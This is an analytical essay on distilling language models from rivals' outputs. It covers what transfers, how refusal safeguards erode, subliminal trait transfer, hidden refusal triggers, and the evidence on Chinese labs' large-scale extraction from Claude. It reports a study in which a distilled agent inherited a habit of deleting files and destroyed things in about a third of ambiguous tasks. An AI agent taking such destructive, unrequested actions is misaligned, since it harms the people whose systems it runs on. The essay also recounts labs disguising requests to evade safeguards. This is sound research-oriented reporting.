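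The success of s1 with only 1,000 examples fits this explanation. Nobody could teach a model competition mathematics from scratch with so few examples, so most of the ability must already have been in Qwen2.5. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes reasoning ability as latent in the pretrained weights, with the examples bringing it out. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues had similarly described fine-tuning as a way to train a model to draw on its own knowledge. They also warned that training a student to repeat facts it has not learned may teach it to answer confidently even when it is guessing.

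A laboratory could in principle transfer broad knowledge by collecting enough of a model's answers. Gudibande and colleagues thought this would take a collection close to the scale of pretraining, and doubted it was feasible. Even OpenThoughts 3, with 10 billion tokens, is 0.5 per cent the size of a two-trillion-token pretraining set.

GPQA Diamond does not fit neatly into this division. It requires a lot of scientific knowledge, but Guha and colleagues' student raised its score from 24.6 to 53.7 per cent. Each question has four possible answers, so the original model did no better than guessing. It may have learned the relevant science in pretraining but been unable to combine the facts over several steps until it trained on the traces. It may also have learned some new science, since the training set included 100,000 science examples.

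### When a student can equal or beat its teacher

A student can come close to its teacher on a test if pretraining has already given it most of the necessary knowledge and the teacher's examples are similar to the test. Both conditions held for s1 on AIME, and they partly held for the LLaMA model trained on ChatGPT's outputs for Natural Questions, which stayed four points behind ChatGPT. Matching a teacher across everything it can do is much harder, and none of the experiments above came close.

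A student can look stronger when it is compared with models other than its teacher. Yang and colleagues' larger student scored 24.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, just ahead of GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 and an Alibaba programming model with 480 billion weights, but about 15 points behind its teacher. When each model had one attempt per problem, none of DeepSeek's six students beat R1 on any test DeepSeek reported for them.

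A student given many attempts can outscore a teacher given one. When DeepSeek let its distilled models try each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, even the student with 7 billion weights scored 83.3 per cent, above the 79.8 per cent that R1 averaged on single attempts. R1 scored 86.7 per cent by the same method, so it was still ahead when both had 64 attempts. But many attempts by a small model may be good enough for someone who only needs the right answer.

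To do better than its teacher overall, a student needs information that the teacher's answers don't contain. Checking those answers could provide some, but Guha and colleagues tried several ways of filtering out bad answers, and none did significantly better than keeping them all. Wrong answers may still contain useful reasoning, as Yang and colleagues found with DeepSeek's failed attempts.

Reinforcement learning after distillation is a more promising source of new information for the student, because the student gets feedback on its own attempts. Two projects used it to train DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion weights further, on 57,000 and 119,000 problems. The model's average score on the 12 tests that Guha and colleagues used rose from 42.9 per cent to 52.9 and 51.6 per cent. On AIME 2024, the better of the two resulting models reached 71 per cent, still below R1.

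A student could also overtake its teacher if its own pretraining were better, since it would then need the teacher only for the skills it lacked. Lambert expects distillation to be most useful when a developer enters a new field where a rival is far ahead. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories have a large lead. A developer that is behind could collect some of their models' answers to physics questions and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. DeepSeek concluded from its own experiments that distillation was economical and effective, but thought that going beyond human intelligence might still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

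## What a teacher's outputs leave behind, and what they carry unasked

A laboratory that trains a student model on the answers of another company's model gets a better student, but it doesn't get the teacher's weights, its training data and code, or the pretrained model it was built from. The laboratory also doesn't learn which of the company's experiments failed.

### Building the next model

These gaps matter little to a laboratory that only wants to use its student, but more when it starts work on a successor. The laboratory then has to decide how large the new model should be, what text to train it on and in what order, and the teacher's answers show only the results of its makers' decisions. Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that imitation gives a copier no direct way to improve on choices such as how the teacher's makers had people label examples. They added that a student picks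 up the teacher's weaknesses and biases.

Failed experiments are probably the hardest thing to recover, because a finished model contains no record of them. DeepSeek published its finding that reinforcement learning alone did little for a model with 7 billion weights. A competitor with only R1's answers would have had to repeat the failed runs to learn this. Yaita Kinbei got his missing technique from a visiting blacksmith. A laboratory could similarly hire a rival's engineer, but it can't get this knowledge by sending more prompts.

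The copier keeps the answers it collected, and its engineers gain experience from filtering them, running the training and fixing what goes wrong. But that experience teaches them how to train a student, and only the reinforcement learning that follows resembles what the teacher's makers did.

### Whether safeguards survive

Companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that illicitly distilled models "are unlikely to retain those safeguards". It gave no measurements, and it has an interest in presenting such copying as dangerous.

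The 2023 study of ChatGPT imitators suggests the opposite. Gudibande and colleagues tested their students on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that often lead models to write offensive text. The more ChatGPT conversations a student had trained on, the less toxic its text became, because it learned to decline as ChatGPT does. The original LLaMA models had not been trained to refuse, so almost any example of polite refusal improved them. The test also measures offensive language, so a model that does well on it might still help someone build a weapon.

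People who copy models today usually start with one that already refuses harmful requests. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to those refusals. They trained three small open-weight models on harmless instructions and the answers of a larger model from the same family, then measured how many harmful requests from the HarmBench collection each student fulfilled. They trained some students with the markers that chat models use to separate the user's words from the model's, and others on plain text, but tested all of them with the markers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests fulfilled.

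| Student | Before training | Trained on the dataset's own answers, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

All three students became less safe after distillation in the chat format, although none of the training text was harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers, with no teacher, also made them less safe, and it reduced Qwen's safety slightly more than distillation did. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from further training of any kind, which erodes refusals the student had already learned.

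Budathoki and colleagues think the student's format is the main cause. Their figures leave some doubt, since the Llama student fulfilled only 13.4 per cent of the requests when it used the chat markers but its teacher did not. They also gave the students the teacher's full probabilities, which an outsider would not have.

Training on text alone can have the same effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, found that training on even a safer model's own refusals made two of three students clearly less safe, though removing the borderline answers helped. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a Llama model trained on a medical model's answers responded unsafely to 43 of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 23 before training. The teacher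 responded unsafely to 33, so it had few safeguards to pass on. The student in *DART* (2026) learned its teacher's reasoning about when differences between groups of people matter, but not the restraint that kept the teacher's wording harmless.

A laboratory can distil safe behaviour if it sets out to. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), researchers had a small Qwen model write refusals and trained one of DeepSeek's distilled models on them, which cut its rate of unsafe answers by 14.3 percentage points. When they reversed the roles, the Qwen model's reasoning ability fell by 22.6 points. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused nearly everything, including harmless requests, but its students became safer without becoming as unhelpful as the teacher. The choice of teacher also matters, though *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that larger or more capable teachers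 did not reliably produce safer students.

Anthropic's prediction is therefore plausible, but the main reason is probably what copiers choose to collect. A laboratory that wants a rival's programming skill sends programming questions, gets few refusals and has little reason to keep them. Companies also check requests and answers with separate filters, which a student cannot inherit because they run outside the teacher. A distilled model's safety depends largely on the copier's own post-training. None of these experiments tested a model that one of the accused laboratories had trained on Claude's answers.

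Distillation may also damage behaviour unrelated to refusing. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue that a student can match its teacher on ordinary tests while becoming less truthful or worse at moral judgements. The training text may contain few examples of truthfulness or moral judgement, and a small student tends to learn the most common patterns. They measured how strongly a model prefers a good answer to a bad one, for instance that fortune cookies come from San Francisco rather than China.

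They report scores for six distilled models with between 120 million and 1.2 billion weights, but none for the teachers, so their results do not show how much trustworthiness the models lost in distillation. The results do show that a developer can repair a student afterwards without the original training text. Small adjustments based on pairs of good and bad answers improved the scores by 1.6 to 8.6 per cent and worsened the models' ability to predict ordinary text by at most 1.6 per cent.

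### Abilities the teacher does not show

A model can often do more than it normally does. Training it to refuse questions about weapons leaves most of the relevant knowledge in its weights, and a little further training can get it to answer those questions. Unlearning methods are meant to remove such knowledge, but they too mostly suppress it.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a suppressed ability passes to a student. They pretrained a small, 100-million-weight model on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and then suppressed its Korean. They trained a student of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. Finally, they trained both models on Korean text for up to 500 steps to see how quickly the language came back.

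The suppressed teacher recovered its Korean quickly, while the student learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The result was similar when the researchers suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. The student resisted relearning less when they had suppressed the teacher's ability poorly.

Another of their experiments showed that the student's starting weights matter. They trained two students to match a model that had never learned the unwanted skill. One student began from random weights and the other from the original model, which had the skill. Both matched the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but the one that began from the original model regained the skill much faster. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers but differ in what they can do after a little more training.

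A teacher's outputs pass on what the teacher does, not everything it could do. If a company has suppressed its model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, an outsider can't recover that knowledge by training on ordinary answers. But a commercial student has already been pretrained, and if its pretraining covered the same subject, it may already have the knowledge that the teacher's makers tried to suppress.

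Distilling into a random student costs almost as much as pretraining a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper method, in which they partly damaged the suppressed model's weights and then repaired it by distillation:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) · θ(suppressed) + α · β · N

Here θ is the weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original to replace. A higher α made the unwanted skill harder to recover, but repairing the model took more computing. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained without the unwanted text while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. It also made weapons-related knowledge harder to recover from a model with 2 billion weights, but that model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by nearly five per cent.

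### Traits that pass in unrelated text

Some traits pass from teacher to student even though nobody can see them in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student only on those numbers. When they ask the student about animals, it favours cats more than it did before the training.

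The effect is most consistent when teacher and student are versions of the same model. One explanation is that the model uses the same weights to continue number sequences and to talk about cats. The instruction to love cats slightly changes how the teacher picks numbers. When a student with the same weights learns to pick numbers that way, the changes to its weights also make its other behaviour more like the teacher's. Training on the same numbers would change a student with different weights in a different way.

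Researchers disagree about how a teacher's trait passes to a student through its outputs. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, summarize two explanations. One group traces the effect to a small number of tokens at which a biased teacher and an unbiased one would choose differently, while another thinks the student learns a single shift in its internal values. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and the transfer grew 1.9 times stronger in Gemma models and 1.3 times in Llama models. They infer that incidental, meaningless features of the weights help to carry the trait.

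The effect may also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the transferred preference weakened or vanished when the short instruction telling the model what it is, such as "You are Qwen", was changed or removed between training and testing. Many experiments on subliminal learning use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them.

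Most copiers of a rival's model train a student with different weights, so the student probably inherits few traits this way. The risk is greater when a company trains one version of its own model on the outputs of another. But later work also found some transfer between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

### Unsafe habits in agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a trait more dangerous than a preference for cats, a habit of deleting files. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files or writing reports. The researchers used 25 word patterns to remove every plan that mentioned deletion, then trained a copy of the original Llama model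 on the rest.

The student faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could destroy something or choose a milder action such as archiving it. In a second test, the student could investigate before acting, and its commands took effect in a simulated system. For comparison, other students learned from two harmless teachers. One teacher had learned unrelated tasks, and the other had learned the same 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action.

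| Model | Chose a destructive action first, plans only | Destroyed something, commands carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher with unrelated tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of the teacher with reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Part of the effect in the first test came from the plans being much shorter than the original model's. Training on them taught every student, even those with harmless teachers, to commit to an action at once. When the students could investigate first, the harmless teachers' students stayed fairly close to the original model, but the deleting teacher's student still destroyed something in a third of cases.

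The size of the effect is uncertain. In three training runs of the same experiment, the students' first choice was destructive in 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent of trials. The researchers had reported larger effects after an earlier, smaller evaluation and withdrew one of their conclusions. When they trained a Qwen student on the Llama teacher's plans, its rate of destructive first choices rose from 16.2 to 25.5 per cent on average, but in one of the three runs it fell below the original model's. The students usually obeyed an explicit instruction not to delete anything, so the habit appeared mainly when instructions left the choice open.

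Dang and colleagues could not find out how the habit passed. They had a second model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed only one of 1,200, and the student's average rate did not fall. The original filter may have revealed information by removing between 39 and 84 per cent of the teacher's plans, which changed the mix of tasks that remained. But the habit also passed in larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans.

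### Test answers and hidden triggers

Some hidden properties pass from teacher to student more easily than others. To compare two kinds, Mansurov and colleagues trained some teachers on questions from a standard test and others to refuse every request that contained a secret trigger, such as a particular number or a combination of common words. They then trained students on either the teachers' text or their output probabilities.

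There is weak evidence that some of the test knowledge passed even through number sequences. On GPQA Diamond, a four-choice science test, four students rose from an average of 26.3 per cent, close to guessing, to 29.4 per cent after training on numbers and 31.1 per cent after training on ordinary text. Trained on numbers, one student scored 29.8 per cent with a teacher that had seen the test and 28.3 per cent with one that had not, a difference of three questions out of 198. Trained on ordinary text, the same student gained five points from the teacher that had seen the test and none from the other.

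A copier may therefore inherit a rival's inflated test score without its student becoming more capable. The gap between the two teachers' students was larger on a school science test, between 3.5 and 8.9 points. But for that test the teacher had trained on separate practice questions, so the student may have gained real knowledge of the subject.

Students trained on the teachers' text did not acquire the secret triggers. The teachers refused at least 98 per cent of requests that contained a trigger, but these students refused only 1.7 per cent on average, slightly less than the original models. When the training prompts don't include a trigger, the teacher's answers contain almost no sign of it. The teacher's probabilities contain more information about what it might have written, and one student trained on them refused 85.5 per cent of triggered requests, although its training data included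 no triggered examples.

Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, on models with about 4 billion weights or fewer. Their result still suggests that distilling through an API, which returns text and at most a few probabilities, protects a copier from some hidden behaviour. A company that distils its own model with full access gets more of the teacher's ability, and may also get more of its hidden faults.

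### Finding the faults

A smith has a better chance of finding the faults in a copied gun than a developer has of finding those in a distilled model. The copy does not inherit a bad weld from the original, because the smith forges his own iron. He does copy flaws in the design, but he can see and measure them. He can also test a new barrel by firing it from a safe distance with more powder than normal. A hidden crack may survive this test and open after a hundred shots, but a gun fails in only a few ways, and a smith can test for most of them.

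A laboratory can't check a student so thoroughly. Reading the training text did not reveal the deletion habit, and neither did the student's scores on standard tests, which stayed close to the original model's. Hadley and Gultepe found that the changes a set of training text would make to a model correlate with the hidden trait. This may one day help with checking, but someone has to know which trait to look for.

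Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks rather than relying on inspecting the data. They caught the habit in their own tests because they had put it there and had written 100 tasks in which deletion was an option. A copier who collects answers from a rival's model doesn't know what habits that model has.

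## What distillation has done for real laboratories

Researchers ran the experiments above on fairly small student models, which they could test before and after training. The Chinese laboratories that American companies accuse of copying train much larger models and rarely show how much a rival's answers improved them. Outsiders must rely on counts from the companies whose models the laboratories queried, statements from two governments, and a few people close to the Chinese firms who spoke to reporters anonymously.

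### The campaigns and their size

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of training on reasoning traces that OpenAI kept hidden. In February 2026, Anthropic published counts of three laboratories' exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger counts. According to Anthropic, the laboratories disguised who was sending the requests. The table gives the counts.

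| Laboratory | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | none | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
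| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given | |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February. DeepSeek's count rose the most steeply. It sent 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July, an average of about 860,000 a day. That daily average is more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic had measured, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day.

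The labs used many of these exchanges for work other than producing training examples. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.AI, used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning Zhipu had already collected. It also had Claude score answers and write tasks. Alibaba used Claude partly for ordinary engineering, such as building reinforcement learning environments, but Anthropic says Alibaba also turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

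According to Anthropic, some laboratories got their prompts from their own customers. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some requests to Claude without telling the customers, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept copies for training, while Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and ran them through Claude later. If so, these laboratories had a large supply of realistic tasks, which Lambert considers one of the hardest things to obtain.

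When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

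The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because a company may use a cheap method heavily even if it could manage without it.

### Teachers released after their students

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the supposed teachers came out.

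| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | On sale before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no |
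| "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" | unclear | unclear |

OpenAI never sold models under the last two names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. At least eight of the twelve models therefore came out too late to have been used to train the original V3 or R1. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after mid-2025, the end of the period the agencies describe.

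The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates, which kept the names V3 and R1. The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* describes an update in late May 2025 that let R1 match the best models from OpenAI and Google again. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews for that update, and GPT-5 for versions of V3 that it released later in the year. If so, most of the list is possible, but it is little evidence about the models that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

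The list does not include OpenAI's o1, the best-known American reasoning model on sale before R1. The skills that DeepSeek supposedly distilled include legal work, creative writing, answering questions and coaching, but not mathematics, where R1's results stood out. The agencies name Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher for MiniMax's M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2.

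The companies may still have distilled American models. Anthropic's counts come from a separate investigation. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian article, reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models train on the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. However, the agencies' list is not a reliable guide to which teacher contributed to which student.

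### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The most disputed claim about a single model is that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and said that it outperformed every major model except Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable. He gave no source or technical basis, as @IT's *AIにもサプライチェーン管理が必要？* (2026) notes. In September the agencies repeated the claim, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

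Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. A model of K3's size takes months to pretrain, so Fable's answers could only have played a part near the end of post-training. Given this timeline, Lambert thinks that Fable 5, as a teacher, "likely had no impact" on K3. Moonshot could still have used some of Fable's answers, since a lab can start collecting them quickly, as MiniMax's switch showed. But it would have had little time to filter them, train on them and follow up with reinforcement learning.

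Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits original changes to the model's architecture. Those changes could account for much of the improvement even if Moonshot also trained on Claude's answers, so the denial is little evidence of whether it did. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the American claims and that some praised K3's technical innovations.

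The best public evidence against Moonshot is K3's output. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Lambert attributes such slips to fine-tuning on another model's text, which trains the student to predict phrases common in its teacher's output.

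K3's slips suggest that it learned from text written by Claude, but they don't show which Claude model wrote it. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot sending requests mainly to Opus models. The only campaign against Fable in the report is Zhipu's, which targeted Fable's cybersecurity skills and which Zhipu gave up because of the model's safeguards. Anthropic has the server records, and would probably have publicised a successful campaign against its best public model. K3 therefore probably learned something from Claude, but the claim that it learned much from Fable 5 is poorly supported.

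### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry answered the advisory on 9 September, calling the accusation baseless, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards, saying American developers had disclosed that they distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

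The Foreign Ministry also rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports.

American laboratories do learn from Chinese models. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines Lab, which pretrained its model Inkling itself but began fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and forbids customers from training competing models on its answers. The ministry is right that both sides use the same technique, but the American complaint is mainly about the lack of permission.

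### How much the laboratories gained

In February Lambert used Anthropic's first counts to estimate the effect. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. His own team's Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. He concluded in Interconnects that the answers could meaningfully improve the two companies' post-training, but he did not consider them "a crucial factor".

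Anthropic's later counts weaken the part of Lambert's argument that rests on volume. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, a deliberately low assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain more than seven times as many tokens as Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek's use is no longer small either. Only a fraction of this text would have gone into training, but Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's campaign in February because it had produced too little data, and that objection no longer applies.

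Other objections do not depend on volume. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls the effect of distilling frontier models "oversold". He thinks a teacher's answers help reinforcement learning get started, but the hard part is building a wide range of tasks, scoring that the student cannot trick, and a training system that runs reliably on many chips. Lambert, too, thinks distillation is losing importance, since reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to.

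Anthropic's September report partly weakens Beren's argument, because it describes Claude helping with some of that harder work. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and Alibaba used it to develop environments for reinforcement learning. Any programmer who uses Claude gets this kind of help, so it is distillation only in a loose sense. But a laboratory that loses access to Claude also loses this help.

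Beren also argues that other sources could replace the teacher model. American laboratories pay specialists in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. He regards this as distilling from humans, while Chinese laboratories distil from American models and from each other's. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, but collecting answers from a model is much cheaper and easier. If he is right, distillation mainly saves money and development time, and a laboratory could reach much the same result without it.

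DeepSeek's own R1-Zero supports his view. DeepSeek trained it from its large pretrained V3 model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding answers that were correct and in the required format. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from about 16 to over 70 per cent, and it began to write longer reasoning and check its own steps. Its reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek used some example traces when it trained R1.

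DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a laboratory can train a model to reason without copying a teacher's traces. That result doesn't establish that this route is as cheap, or that it works as well for smaller models. In DeepSeek's own tests, smaller models gained more from R1's traces. A laboratory with a strong pretrained model and enough chips can do without a teacher, but one that lacks either would lose more without one.

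In February, Anthropic wrote that the accused laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September, it said its own research had found significant gains in agentic tasks, coding and reasoning from distilling fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. It gave no scores or details of the experiments, but the claim is plausible because outside researchers have raised test scores sharply with as few as 1,000 well-chosen examples.

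Anthropic's broader claim that distilled reasoning can improve performance across many subjects is harder to accept without those details. Guha and colleagues' student model, for example, improved greatly at mathematics but not on Humanity's Last Exam.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party sided with Anthropic, finding in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Those firms can explain why they use Chinese models, but they are unlikely to know much about how Chinese laboratories trained them. The committees also drew on the September advisory, classified briefings and talks with American AI developers, so their finding is not fully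 independent of the agencies' and companies' claims.

The two sides may disagree less than their language suggests. A laboratory can make distillation central to its daily work because it is convenient, as the agencies claim, and still do nearly as well without it, as Beren claims. How much a laboratory depends on distillation becomes clear only when it can no longer get the other model's answers.

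### What happened when access shrank

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted from Claude by about 90 to 99 per cent, according to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

The figure is Anthropic's own estimate. It covers only the extraction the company detects, and it leaves out anything the same laboratories collect from other companies' models. But according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of its safeguards, so it probably believes that the copying does real harm.

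Beren had not expected a loss of access to hamper Chinese laboratories massively. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* had predicted a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, since large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products.

Reuters reported the first apparent effects on 26 November, in an article The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too, and that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use.

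This is the best evidence so far that distillation mattered to these companies' schedules, because it comes from people close to them and concerns what happened after they lost access. It is still weak. Reuters did not name its sources, who may find it easier to blame foreign restrictions than their own engineering problems, and "partly" could mean almost any share of the delay. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 in the same week, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion.

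Flagship models were delayed even before the new safeguards existed. In 2025 DeepSeek postponed its R2 model amid a shortage of Nvidia chips, and its chief executive was reportedly unhappy with the model's performance. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had also failed to train its latest model on Huawei's chips.

Changes in access to chips also make the effect of distillation harder to judge in 2026. On 19 November the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies above roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

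The chip rule can't explain much of a delay that people were already describing a week after it took effect. Companies may have reacted early, though, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. The rule is the main cause of the longer delays in the Reuters report. One source said it could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until around the middle of 2027. That estimate does not include any effect from safeguards against distillation.

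Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the two measures affect different stages of training. Losing a teacher model's answers hurts post-training, and therefore the intermediate releases that improve an existing model. Losing chips mainly hurts the large pretraining runs behind a new flagship. Chan's distinction suggests that an intermediate release would be a better test than GLM-5.5, which is probably a new and much larger model, so both measures would affect it.

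If distillation matters as much as the American agencies claim, updates to existing models should become rarer or weaker over the next year, even at laboratories with enough chips. GLM-5.4 does not fit that prediction, but Z.AI may have trained it on answers it had already collected. Reuters also reported no delay at Alibaba, which had used Claude more than any other laboratory in Anthropic's counts. This fits Interconnected's prediction that large companies would suffer less.

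### What the copier keeps

Once Tokitaka had paid for his two guns, the Portuguese could not take them back or limit how often a smith examined them. When the smiths failed to close the barrel, they still had the guns and could have gone on trying for years. But the owner of a closed model can cut off a laboratory's access before the laboratory has collected the answers it needs.

The laboratory can still use the answers it has stored, and whatever the student learned from them stays in its weights. An open-weight teacher is much like Tokitaka's guns, because a laboratory that has downloaded it can query it for as long as it likes. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes an open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b.

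With the newest closed models, Chinese laboratories are more like the Native nations of eastern North America, who owned their guns but depended on traders for powder. When one colony cut them off, they could usually buy from another. Moonshot similarly moved from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to Google's and Meta's. It can keep doing this only while at least one company leaves a strong model less well protected.

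## Whether distillation lowers the barrier further than hardware copying did

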